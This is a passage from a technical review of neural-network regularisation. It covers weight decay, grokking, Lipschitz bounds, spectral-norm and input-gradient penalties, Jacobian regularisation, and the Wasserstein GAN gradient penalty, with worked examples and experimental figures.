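But gradient descent may fail to find these solutions. A product of several numbers has almost no slope near zero. In one example by Xu and colleagues, a weight that starts with the wrong sign never crosses zero unless the learning rate adapts.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the effect in attention layers by the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. In language models with 125 million parameters, weight decay with λ = 0.1, the usual value for large models, noticeably reduced this share compared with no decay. They trained with AdamW, which their main theorems do not cover. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the two penalties almost coincided for every attention head, as the theory predicts for a model trained with decay.

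Han and colleagues repeated the measurement on a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters and found almost full rank at λ = 0.1. Raising λ to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the key–query product but left the product of the value and output matrices close to full rank. The low-rank bias therefore seems real but may be weak at ordinary settings.

Low rank is not always an advantage either. With λ = 0.25 on the feed-forward layers, Kobayashi and colleagues found a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 11.63 without decay on the attention layers, 11.52 at λ = 0.1 and 11.58 at λ = 0.25. Decay on the feed-forward layers had a larger effect. With attention decay at 0.1, raising feed-forward decay from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52.

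### Grokking

A network sometimes moves from one kind of solution to another long after it has fitted its training data. Researchers reported this in 2022 in transformers trained on small arithmetic tasks, such as modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face. The networks soon answered every training example correctly but failed on new ones. Much later, their accuracy on new examples rose sharply. This late jump is called grokking.

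A common explanation gives weight decay the main role. A network can memorise the training answers or learn a rule that produces them, and both solutions bring the main loss close to zero. The gradient of the main loss then almost vanishes, so decay becomes the strongest influence on the weights. If the rule needs smaller weights than memorisation, decay gradually moves the network towards the rule. The long delay fits this account because decay acts slowly.

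Weight decay alone cannot explain grokking, however. *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which weight decay induced grokking and another in which it was not enough. It also cites work linking grokking to the size of the initial weights, the amount of training data and the scale of the outputs.

Their own experiments add evidence about the function's slope. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier with oversized initial weights and weight decay, a setup known to produce grokking. In some runs they also penalised the input gradient, the rate at which the outputs change with each input, at the training examples. With the same weight decay, this penalty reduced the number of steps needed to reach 85% test accuracy by a factor of 7.56 under a cross-entropy loss and 1.69 under a squared loss. When they instead used the extra term to keep the input gradient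 large, the network did not generalise.

The strength of weight decay therefore did not determine whether or when these networks grokked. A penalty on the input gradient can also shrink the weights, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of slope from that of weight norm.

Walker and colleagues conclude that alignment between the input gradients and the training examples causes grokking, and that their penalty encourages this alignment. This conclusion looks too general, because on modular addition the penalty did not speed up grokking unless they froze the network's embeddings, the vectors that represent each number. They suggest that the network normally learns an arithmetic algorithm that relies on reshaping the embeddings, while their penalty steers it towards a solution more like ordinary classification. If so, grokking on modular addition, the original example, needs a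 different explanation from grokking in the digit classifier.

### Decay in pretraining and results after fine-tuning

In grokking, decay eventually improves performance on the training task itself. Han and colleagues looked for a benefit that appears only when a language model goes on to learn something else. They compared models with different amounts of decay in pretraining, fine-tuned them on six sets of step-by-step reasoning problems and averaged the results:

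| Model design | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The best value after fine-tuning was above the usual 0.1 in every case and never below the best value for pretraining. The 4-billion-parameter result is the least precise, because the only values tried at that size were 0, 0.1 and 1.0.

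The conflict is clearest in the model trained longest. Its validation loss after pretraining rose from 2.609 at λ = 0.1 to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, yet the two versions with stronger decay did noticeably better on the reasoning problems after fine-tuning. Choosing the base model by validation loss would have selected the worst of the three for this purpose. Stronger decay also reduced accuracy on five general benchmarks before fine-tuning, from 61% at λ = 0.1 to 60% at 0.3 and 56% at 1.0. A value of 0.3 appears to improve reasoning with little loss of general ability, while 1.0 reduces it considerably.

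Han and colleagues produced 216 fine-tuned models, varying the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used in fine-tuning, to check that the effect did not depend on one fine-tuning recipe. More weight decay in pretraining still led to better results. This decay pulls weights towards zero before fine-tuning begins, unlike methods that keep a model near its pretrained weights during fine-tuning.

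The reason for the benefit is less certain. With more weight decay, linear classifiers predicted a text's sentiment and topic more accurately from the model's internal activations, the attention matrices had lower rank, and the gap between training and validation loss was smaller. Han and colleagues describe these links as correlational because changing the decay strength λ changes all three at once.

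It is also unclear how far the result extends to the largest models. Developers now train some models on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. The λ that gave the best results after fine-tuning fell from 1.0 to 0.3 when training increased from 20 to 140 tokens per parameter, so it may fall further at 2,000.

### Strong decay when data are scarce

Very strong decay has its clearest benefit at the opposite extreme, when a model has far more parameters than its data would normally justify. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models on just 200 million tokens of web text, with as many passes over the data as helped. With the usual λ of 0.1, larger models eventually overfitted. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after tuning of the learning rate and number of passes. The pattern changed when they tuned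 the decay as well:

| Parameters | Best λ | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

Each larger model now had a lower validation loss than the one before. At the peak learning rate of 0.001, a weight that gets no gradient from the main loss halves in about 220 steps with λ = 3.2, compared with about 6,900 with λ = 0.1. The standard recipe would need an estimated 2.09 times as much data to match the best 1.4-billion-parameter model. Kim and colleagues estimate that this factor would rise to 2.29 with unlimited parameters, but they extrapolate from a curve fitted to only four model sizes.

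Later experiments support the main finding. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.5 steadily improved ordinary language models trained many times on the same text, and 0.1 did not prevent overfitting. The choice of λ can also affect which kind of model appears better. Several studies had found that diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order, learn more from scarce data than ordinary models, which predict one word after another. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reproduced this gap on 100 million tokens at λ = 0.1, with losses of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. When both used much stronger weight decay, their losses were comparable at all three sizes tested, from 140 million to 664 million parameters.

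The benefit of weight decay seems to depend on repeating the training data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1 billion parameters gained nothing from decay in a single pass over 96 billion tokens, and learned faster without it. When the diffusion models made 96 passes over 1 billion tokens, decay improved their final results on every measure. Kim and colleagues also found no benefit from decay when they continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. That model had already learned from a vast amount of other data, so it was less prone to overfitting than a model trained from scratch.

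### Weight norm as a predictor

Despite these results, smaller weights are not a safe basis for predicting which of two trained networks will do better on new data. Rescaling the single ReLU unit's weights changed the penalty but none of its predictions, and rescaling weights before a normalisation layer has the same effect.

Comparing the lowest norm that can produce each function, rather than the norm of the actual weights, would remove the effect of rescaling. But Savarese and colleagues fitted two networks to the same ten points that had the same lowest norm and still made different predictions between the points. For deep networks, nobody has a practical formula for this minimum.

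Experiments on trained networks also raise doubts. In the image experiments by D'Angelo and colleagues, runs with the same weight norm had different test errors. Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reliably reduced the weight norm in shorter runs, but worsened the validation loss in their longest runs of the same model.

Kim and colleagues found a more surprising exception when they averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. The best settings for a large group used about half as much weight decay and twice as many passes over the data as those for a single model. Each member overfitted more on its own, but the estimated loss of a very large group fell from 3.34 to 3.27. Kim and colleagues suggest that members which overfit more may pick up different features of the data.

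Strong weight decay can be useful even if the weight norm is a poor predictor, because decay also affects how fast the weight vectors rotate during training. Kosson and colleagues ran a test with weight vectors of fixed length. Repeating it on 200 million tokens, and comparing the result with training at λ = 3.2, would show whether small weights prevent overfitting when data are scarce.

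## Penalties on a network's Lipschitz bound

Small weights are an unreliable sign of a well-behaved network, so a more direct way to get smooth outputs is to penalise steepness. The natural measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. However, nobody knows how to calculate K quickly enough to use it as an auxiliary loss.

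K is hard to compute even for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. For a given input, each unit is either on or off, and while that pattern stays the same the network is linear, with a slope matrix that is easy to compute. K is the largest spectral norm among the slope matrices of all the patterns that occur. But n hidden units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, about a million for 20 units and 10³⁰ for 100. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved that finding K for such networks is NP-hard, so no method can always find it in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP.

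Training would also require recomputing K at every step. In practice, researchers penalise either a Lipschitz bound, which is guaranteed to be at least K, or an estimate from below, found by searching for inputs where the network's output changes rapidly.

### The product bound

The usual bound follows from the way layers compose. If one layer magnifies a change at most threefold and the next at most fourfold, the two together magnify it at most twelvefold. For layers g and h with Lipschitz constants K_g and K_h,

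‖h(g(x)) − h(g(x′))‖ ≤ K_h·‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ K_h·K_g·‖x − x′‖

In a linear layer Wx + b, the bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, so the layer's constant is the spectral norm of W, written σ(W). A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. For a network with D weight matrices and ReLU units in between, this gives

K ≤ σ(W1)·σ(W2)·…·σ(W_D)

Activation functions and residual blocks also contribute factors to the bound. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, corrected some previously reported values. The sigmoid function has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4 rather than 1, and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a constant of about 1.13. Using 1 for GELU in a network with twelve such layers would understate the bound by a factor of more than four. A residual block, which adds its input x to a computed term φ(x),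 has a constant of at most 1 + K_φ, so ten blocks with K_φ = 1 give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Batch normalisation needs a factor too. Halving the weights in front of it doubles this factor, so the product stays the same.

### From small weights to a small bound

Two inequalities connect the product bound to the squared-weight penalty. A matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its Frobenius norm, and the geometric mean of several positive numbers never exceeds their ordinary mean. Applying the second fact to the squared Frobenius norms of the D layers gives

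product of spectral norms ≤ product of Frobenius norms ≤ (‖θ‖²/D)^(D/2)

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of all the squared weights, leaving out the biases. Small weights therefore force the bound to be small, but they have to be very small. To guarantee K ≤ 1 in this way, the squared weights must add up to no more than 1 per layer on average. In a layer of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, that means a typical weight of 0.001.

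Much of the slack comes from the first inequality. A matrix with 100 singular values all equal to 1 has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10. For ten such matrices, the product of the spectral norms is 1, while the product of the Frobenius norms is ten billion.

For example, let f(x) = W2·ReLU(W1·x), where W1 is the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, and W2 is the row vector (0, 4). The second layer gives the first hidden unit zero weight, so f(x) = 4·max(0, x2).

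| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True Lipschitz constant | slope of 4·max(0, x2) | 4 |
| Product of spectral norms | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | √10 × 4 | 12.6 |
| Bound from total weight size | (26/2)¹ | 13 |

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't imply a small product bound. Replacing the 3 with 300 doesn't change the function but raises the product bound from 12 to 1,200. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved that for every ReLU network, there are networks that compute the same function with arbitrarily large product bounds. A small product bound doesn't imply small weights either. Multiplying W1 by 100 and dividing W2 by 100 keeps the bound at 12 but raises the squared size of the weights from 26 to about 100,000.

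### Spectral-norm penalties

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, proposed to minimise

main loss + (λ/2)·(σ(W1)² + … + σ(W_D)²)

This penalty resembles ordinary weight decay, which sums the squares of all the singular values, but counts only the largest one in each layer. Yoshida and Miyato argue that weight decay shrinks a layer in every direction and may lose useful information about the input, while their penalty acts only on the direction that the layer stretches most.

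In an experiment on handwritten digits, Hsieh and colleagues instead penalised the logarithm of the product bound, which is the sum of log σ(W) over the layers. Kuang and colleagues penalised the product itself. These choices differ in their gradients. In the table, v is the unit input vector that W stretches most, u is the direction of Wv, and P is the product bound, which is 12 in the example.

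| Penalty | Gradient for one layer | Gradient for W1 = diag(3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the squared weights | W | diag(3, 1) |
| Half the squared spectral norms | σ·uvᵀ | diag(3, 0) |
| Logarithm of the product | uvᵀ/σ | diag(0.33, 0) |
| Product | (P/σ)·uvᵀ | diag(4, 0) |

All three spectral penalties act to shrink the weight of 3, which the network does not use, but not the weight of 1. If training reduces the 3 to 1 and the other weights do not change, the product bound falls to 4, which is the network's true Lipschitz constant.

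Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, object that Yoshida and Miyato penalise a sum, although the bound is a product, P. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the layers of a ReLU network can be rescaled against one another without changing the function or P. For a given P, the penalty, which is half the sum of the squared spectral norms, is lowest when the norms are all equal. With D layers, this minimum is (D/2)·P^(2/D), which increases with P. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (2018) relates the sum to the product by a similar inequality. The incentive to reduce P weakens with depth, since halving P halves this minimum in a two-layer network but lowers it by only 13% in a ten-layer one.

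Halving P always lowers the logarithmic penalty by the same amount, at any depth. Hsieh and colleagues say only that the logarithm makes training easier. A likely reason is that the gradient of the plain product grows with P, which can reach the millions in a deep network. A drawback of the logarithm is that it falls without limit as the weights approach zero, while a classifier's main loss stays finite there. For any λ above zero, the combined objective therefore has no global minimum, and training must settle at a local one.

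Yoshida and Miyato used their penalty to try to improve accuracy on new images. With batches of 64 images, it gave higher accuracy than weight decay in two of four comparisons and lower accuracy in the other two. With batches of 4,096, it gave higher accuracy in all four, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. The convolutional networks they tested are long outdated, so the result is little evidence about models trained today.

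### Power iteration

Computing any of these penalties requires the spectral norm of every layer at every training step. A full singular value decomposition would be too slow, so the standard method is power iteration. It starts from a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by the layer's weight matrix W and then by Wᵀ. Each round multiplies the part of v along a singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. The ratio ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ then approaches the spectral norm.

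For W1 = diag(3, 1) and a start at (1, 1), the first ratio is √10/√2, or 2.24. After one round, the vector is (9, 1) and the ratio is 2.98. After two, they are (81, 1) and 2.9998. The ratio always approaches the spectral norm from below, so a guaranteed bound requires enough rounds or an added margin for error.

Yoshida and Miyato needed only one round per step during training, because the weights change so little between steps that the previous v is a good starting point.

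Computing the gradient takes equally little computation. The spectral norm is the largest value of uᵀWv over all unit vectors u and v. At the maximum, small changes in their directions do not change the value to first order, so one can hold both vectors fixed and differentiate with respect to W alone. This gives uvᵀ without backpropagating through the rounds of power iteration. The method fails when the two largest singular values are exactly equal, but Yoshida and Miyato dismiss that case because rounding errors make it practically impossible.

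For convolutional layers, Yoshida and Miyato flattened the layer's small set of filter weights into a matrix and took its spectral norm. Gouk and colleagues point out that this is not the matrix that the layer applies to a whole image. For example, a one-dimensional filter that adds each value to its neighbour flattens to the row (1, 1), which has a norm of 1.41, but the filter doubles a constant signal (ignoring the edges). For ten such layers, the flattened norms multiply to 32, while the network magnifies a constant signal 1,024 times, so the product is not an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Power iteration on the layer itself, with a forward pass in place of W and a backward pass in place of Wᵀ, estimates the correct norm. Scaman and Virmaux showed that standard deep-learning software can do this automatically for any linear layer.

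### Why the bound is loose

The product bound equals K only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. In the example, W1 stretches the first coordinate most, but W2 uses only the second, so the bound of 12 is three times the true value.

Each additional layer can add misalignment, which makes the bound looser. Scaman and Virmaux analysed an idealised case with very wide layers, a single dominant singular value in each and random directions. In this case, even the most favourable pattern of active units passes on only a fraction 1/π of what the bound assumes at each layer of activations. A network with five weight matrices has four such layers, so the bound is too large by a factor of about π⁴, or 97.

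They also trained small networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With so few inputs, checking a fine grid of points gives a good approximation to K:

| Layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product of spectral norms | K from grid search | Spectral product ÷ K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

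The true Lipschitz constant less than tripled between 4 and 10 layers, while the product of the layers' spectral norms grew almost 600-fold. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product was 36 million.

Biases are another source of looseness, because they affect which units are active together and the product bound does not account for them. The function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) equals ReLU(x), so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Adding a bias to the second unit gives ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 10), which has a slope of 3 between x = 0 and x = 5 and therefore a constant of 3. Both functions have the same weights, so the product bound for each is √13 × √2, or about 5.1.

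All of these figures come from networks that were not trained to have a small bound. Kuang and colleagues argue that the bound tightens once training penalises it, because so many different sets of weights compute the same function that training can often lower the bound without changing the function. They prove this for a linear network that must reproduce its input exactly, where minimising the product of spectral norms brings it down to 1, the network's true Lipschitz constant. For networks with activation functions, they offer only experiments.

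### Tighter bounds and their cost

Rescaling hidden units can tighten the bound even after training. On a three-layer network for handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds by searching for better scales. A semidefinite method, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices, reached 17.88 but took 4 minutes 46 seconds.

The semidefinite method gives a tighter bound than the product bound because it uses the fact that a ReLU's slope is never negative. In the two-unit example, the terms 3x and 2x enter with opposite signs, so their slopes can cancel but never add up. The semidefinite bound is therefore 3, compared with a product bound of 5.1. It still ignores biases and gives 3 for both versions of the function, although K is 1 for one of them.

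This precision is hard to use in training. ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, note that the semidefinite condition is convex when the weights are fixed but not when training also adjusts them. They found a convex reformulation, but each solution takes time proportional to the cube of the number of hidden units. Splitting the condition into a separate one for each layer takes much less computation, but they prove that the best value for each layer is then its squared spectral norm, which gives the product bound again. Their more scalable method avoids the full problem by projecting the conditions onto small random subspaces.

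Other researchers build networks that satisfy the semidefinite condition by design. Kuang and colleagues compared one such design, called Sandwich, with ordinary ReLU networks whose product bound they penalised until it met a target. On handwritten digits, the ReLU network's training loss was 7.5 times higher than Sandwich's at a target of 10, but slightly lower at targets of about 60 and above. When the researchers replaced ReLU with pairs of cosine and sine functions, whose combined slope never vanishes, the penalised network had a lower loss than Sandwich at eight of the ten targets. The simple bound therefore seems good enough for training if the target is high or the activation function suits it. Every method classified between 98.05% and 98.79% of test digits correctly, so the practical differences were small.

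### Searching for the steepest change

Another approach looks for places where the network is steep instead of using a bound. *CLIP* (Bungert, Raab and colleagues, 2021), unrelated to the image–text model of the same name, keeps a set of input pairs and calculates, for each pair, the change in output divided by the change in input. Before each training step, gradient ascent moves the pairs towards a higher ratio. The step then lowers the main loss plus λ times the highest ratio found.

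Unlike the product bound, this number can never exceed K. For example, two ReLU units can compute the absolute value function as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The product bound for this network is 2, but every pair of positive inputs gives the correct value of 1.

The search may miss the place where the function is steepest. In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, an optimiser looking for the steepest slope found 5.8, whereas the grid search found 17.1. That network had only two inputs, and an image has thousands. Training can also flatten the function at the sampled pairs and leave it steep elsewhere. Moving the pairs at every step reduces this risk, but Bungert and colleagues left the accuracy of the estimate to future work. They did prove a result for the true constant, though not for the sampled estimate. As λ tends to zero, the penalised solutions approach an exact fit with the smallest possible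 K, provided that an exact fit exists and the solutions converge.

A small upper bound on the Lipschitz constant guarantees that the network is smooth everywhere, including on inputs unlike any in the training data. A large upper bound does not prove that the network is steep, because the bound may be loose. A large lower bound does prove it and identifies a pair of inputs between which the output changes sharply, but a small lower bound does not prove that the network is smooth.

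Bungert and colleagues tested their penalty on small classifiers by altering each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2 to cause errors. With training accuracy held near 90%, accuracy on altered handwritten digits was 36% with their penalty and 25% with a squared-weight penalty. On altered pictures of clothing, it was 13% and 6%. At a training accuracy of 95%, the advantage on digits disappeared. On clothing, the networks trained with their penalty were less robust to random noise at every setting. The penalty gave some protection against deliberate changes, but the networks were still far from robust.

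### Self-attention

Transformers are harder to bound. In self-attention, each token's output is a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights also depend on the tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the ordinary version, which compares tokens by their dot product, has no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs can be arbitrarily large.

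A spectral-norm penalty alone cannot give dot-product self-attention a Lipschitz bound that holds for all inputs. In an example with three single-number tokens, x, R and −R, the output for the first token is an average of all three, each weighted in proportion to e raised to the product of its value and x. At x = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. A slight increase in x shifts weight from −R to R, which moves the output more when R is larger. The output's rate of change at x = 0 is (2R² + 1)/3, which is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for every R. Smaller weight matrices slow this growth but don't stop it.

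The simplest remedy is to limit the size of the inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restricts little in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. The resulting Lipschitz constant can still be large. One of the tighter bounds in the review by Luo and colleagues grows roughly with the square of the inputs' size and the square root of the number of tokens.

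Kim and colleagues instead changed the attention formula so that the weights depend on the squared distance between tokens. In the example, R and −R then get almost no weight when they are far from x, so a small change in x no longer changes the output much. This version has a finite Lipschitz bound for all inputs, provided the same matrix produces the queries and the keys. The bound still grows with the number of tokens N, in proportion to √N·log N for Euclidean distances.

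Parts of the transformer other than attention need changing too. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) lists designs that also modify the normalisation layers or reweight the residual blocks. An ordinary residual block returns x + φ(x), which can have a Lipschitz constant of 2 when φ has a constant of 1. If the block instead returns 90% of x plus 10% of φ(x), its constant is at most 1. Newhouse and colleagues have trained transformers under enforced bounds, with some loss of task performance.

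Furuya and colleagues also designed an attention layer that never magnifies a change in the token being processed, as long as the other tokens stay fixed and all inputs are bounded. The layer subtracts a multiple of the attention average from that token, and the largest multiple that preserves this property depends on how large the inputs can be. They proved that networks built from such layers can approximate any function with the same smoothness limits. If the other tokens also change, the Lipschitz constant is finite but can exceed 1.

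## Penalties on the slope at the training data

The product bound covers every input, but it is usually far too large. Penalising the slope only at the training examples takes less computation. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, gives these slopes exactly, so no bound is needed. However, a small slope at the training examples does not guarantee a small slope at any other input.

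Luo and colleagues explain that for a function with one output, the Lipschitz constant K is the largest slope anywhere in the domain. The slopes at the training examples therefore give only a lower bound on K. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, warn that the largest slope on the training data can be a "gross underestimate" of K. They also distinguish penalties on the maximum slope from penalties on the average slope. For x² with inputs between 0 and 3, the maximum slope is 6 and the average slope is 3. Most penalties at the training examples penalize an average slope.

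### Double backpropagation

Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, added a slope term to the loss so that small changes to an input would not change the output. They wanted better results on new data, not protection against attacks. In its common form, the method minimises the average over the training examples of

ℓ(x) + (λ/2)‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖²

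Here ℓ(x) is the main loss on one example, and the loss gradient ∇ₓℓ(x) gives the rate at which that loss changes with each input.

The name describes the computation. One backward pass finds the slope of the loss with respect to the inputs. Training then needs the slope of the penalty with respect to the weights, which takes a second backward pass through the first. A single hidden unit v·g(wx + b), with activation function g, shows what this involves. Its slope with respect to x is

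s = v·w·g′(wx + b)

and a penalty of ½s² changes with the bias b at the rate

s·v·w·g″(wx + b)

Ordinary backpropagation uses only the first derivative g′, but this expression contains the second derivative g″. For ReLU, g″ is zero everywhere except at the bend, where it does not exist. The penalty therefore produces no gradient that pushes a bend away from an example, however close it is.

A slope penalty adds considerable computation. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports that a transformer that classifies images took 0.75 seconds per batch without the penalty and 1.85 seconds with it.

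Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid double backpropagation with a finite difference. They take a step of length h in the direction d in which the loss rises fastest, and use

‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h)²

Training treats d as fixed, so it needs only two ordinary backward passes. On networks for small colour images, this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. The method also measures the actual change in the loss between the example and a point a distance h away, so curvature just beyond the example can affect the penalty.

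### Penalties on the Jacobian

The loss gradient can be small even where the network's scores are steep. With two classes and the standard cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient is (1 − p) times the slope of the difference between the two scores, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. At p = 0.99, the loss gradient is a hundredth of that slope. The penalty therefore has little effect on examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence.

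Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the slopes of the scores instead. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of slopes of all C class scores with respect to all the inputs, and their auxiliary loss is

½ × average of ‖J(x)‖²_F over the training examples

For a linear model, J is the weight matrix, so this penalty is the ordinary squared-weight penalty. The two penalties differ in a network with hidden units.

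Computing J exactly takes one backward pass per class, which means 1,000 passes for ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes. Hoffman and colleagues estimate its norm from a single pass. They draw a random unit vector u with C entries, combine the scores into one number, u·f(x), and compute the gradient of that number, which is uJ. Averaged over all directions of u,

‖J‖²_F = C × average of ‖uJ‖²

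If J is the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4, its squared Frobenius norm is 25. The vector u = (1, 0) gives an estimate of 2 × 9 = 18, and u = (0, 1) gives 2 × 16 = 32. Single estimates are noisy, but their errors largely cancel within a batch. In batches of 100 examples, one random vector per example gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty, and about twice as long in a larger network. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used such a random projection with no loss of accuracy.

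In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the penalty reduced the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1, and test accuracy stayed at about 99%. A squared-weight penalty reduced the norm to 4.6, so small weights also made this network smoother, but by less.

### Input noise as a slope penalty

Adding small random noise to the training inputs has nearly the same effect as penalising the slope. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived this from a Taylor expansion. Take a function f with one input, a target t and the loss ½(f − t)². If noise shifts the input by a small amount ξ, the output becomes

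f(x + ξ) ≈ f + ξf′ + ½ξ²f″

Putting this into the loss and keeping terms up to ξ² gives

½(f − t)² + ξ(f − t)f′ + ½ξ²[f′² + (f − t)f″]

If the noise has mean zero and variance η², the middle term averages to zero and the expected loss is

½(f − t)² + (η²/2)[f′² + (f − t)f″]

The f′² term is a slope penalty with λ = η². The (f − t)f″ term can be negative, which would make it unsuitable as a penalty, but Bishop showed that one can drop it. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, the best f(x) differs from the average target at x only by an amount of order η², although individual targets can lie far from f(x). The average of (f − t)f″ is then also of order η², and the factor η² in front makes the term negligible beside the slope penalty.

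In the toy model from the beginning, f″ is zero, so the match is exact. Noise of variance η² on both inputs adds (η²/2)(w1² + w2²) to the expected loss. Noise of variance 1 therefore gives the weights (0.83, 1.67), the same as a squared-weight penalty with λ = 1. In nonlinear networks, the match holds only for small noise, because larger noise moves the input to where the slope at the example no longer describes the function.

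### Wasserstein GANs and a slope of 1

The smallest slope is not always the best. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into samples such as images, and a second network that compares them with real samples. In a Wasserstein GAN, the second network is a critic that gives each sample a score. Training the critic raises the scores of real samples and lowers those of generated ones. The gap between the two average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves.

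By a duality theorem, the Wasserstein distance equals the largest gap that any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can produce. Without this limit, the critic could widen the gap just by multiplying all its scores. The first Wasserstein GANs imposed the limit by clipping every weight to a small range, but Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping led to overly simple critics. They replaced it with the penalty

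λ × average of (‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²

where D is the critic and x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real sample and a generated one. They used λ = 10.

The target is 1 because the best critic has a slope of 1 along the lines that join optimally matched samples. Suppose all real samples lie at 3 and all generated samples at 0, so the distance is 3. A critic with slope 1 gives a gap of 3. A slope of 0.5 is also within the limit but gives a gap of only 1.5. The penalty does not enforce the limit exactly. For a critic with constant slope s, training minimises −3s + 10(s − 1)², which gives s = 1.15 and a gap of 3.45. If the target were 0, the slope would be 0.15 and the gap 0.45.

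Even that shallow slope indicates which way the generated samples should move. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) reports that targets of 1 and 0 have both worked well in GANs. It also notes that the penalty with target 1 does not necessarily yield the Wasserstein distance, partly because training does not sample from the optimal matching.

Researchers also disagreed about whether to penalise slopes below 1. Gulrajani and colleagues did so because it performed slightly better in early tests. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) penalised only slopes above 1 and found training more stable and less sensitive to λ.

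In a test of 200 randomly chosen network designs, 189 passed a moderate threshold for image quality when trained with the gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues, compared with 42 under the standard GAN objective. These networks are old, but the penalty is still in use, and *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (2026) applies it to a statistical problem.

### Between the training examples

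Suppose the training inputs are whole numbers and all the targets are 0. The constant function f(x) = 0 fits them exactly, and so does

f(x) = sin²(10πx)

which rises to 1 and falls back to 0 ten times between neighbouring whole numbers. Its slope is 10π·sin(20πx). This is zero at every whole number, so the main loss and the slope penalty are both exactly zero, whatever the value of λ. At x = 0.025, however, the slope is 10π, or about 31.4, which is the function's Lipschitz constant.

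| Quantity | f(x) = 0 | f(x) = sin²(10πx) |
|---|---|---|
| Main loss at the training inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared slope at the training inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Largest change in output ÷ change in input, over pairs of training inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Main loss (half the squared error) with input noise of standard deviation 0.05 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Mean squared slope at random points between the training inputs | 0 | 493 |
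| Total bending between neighbouring training inputs | 0 | 1,257 |
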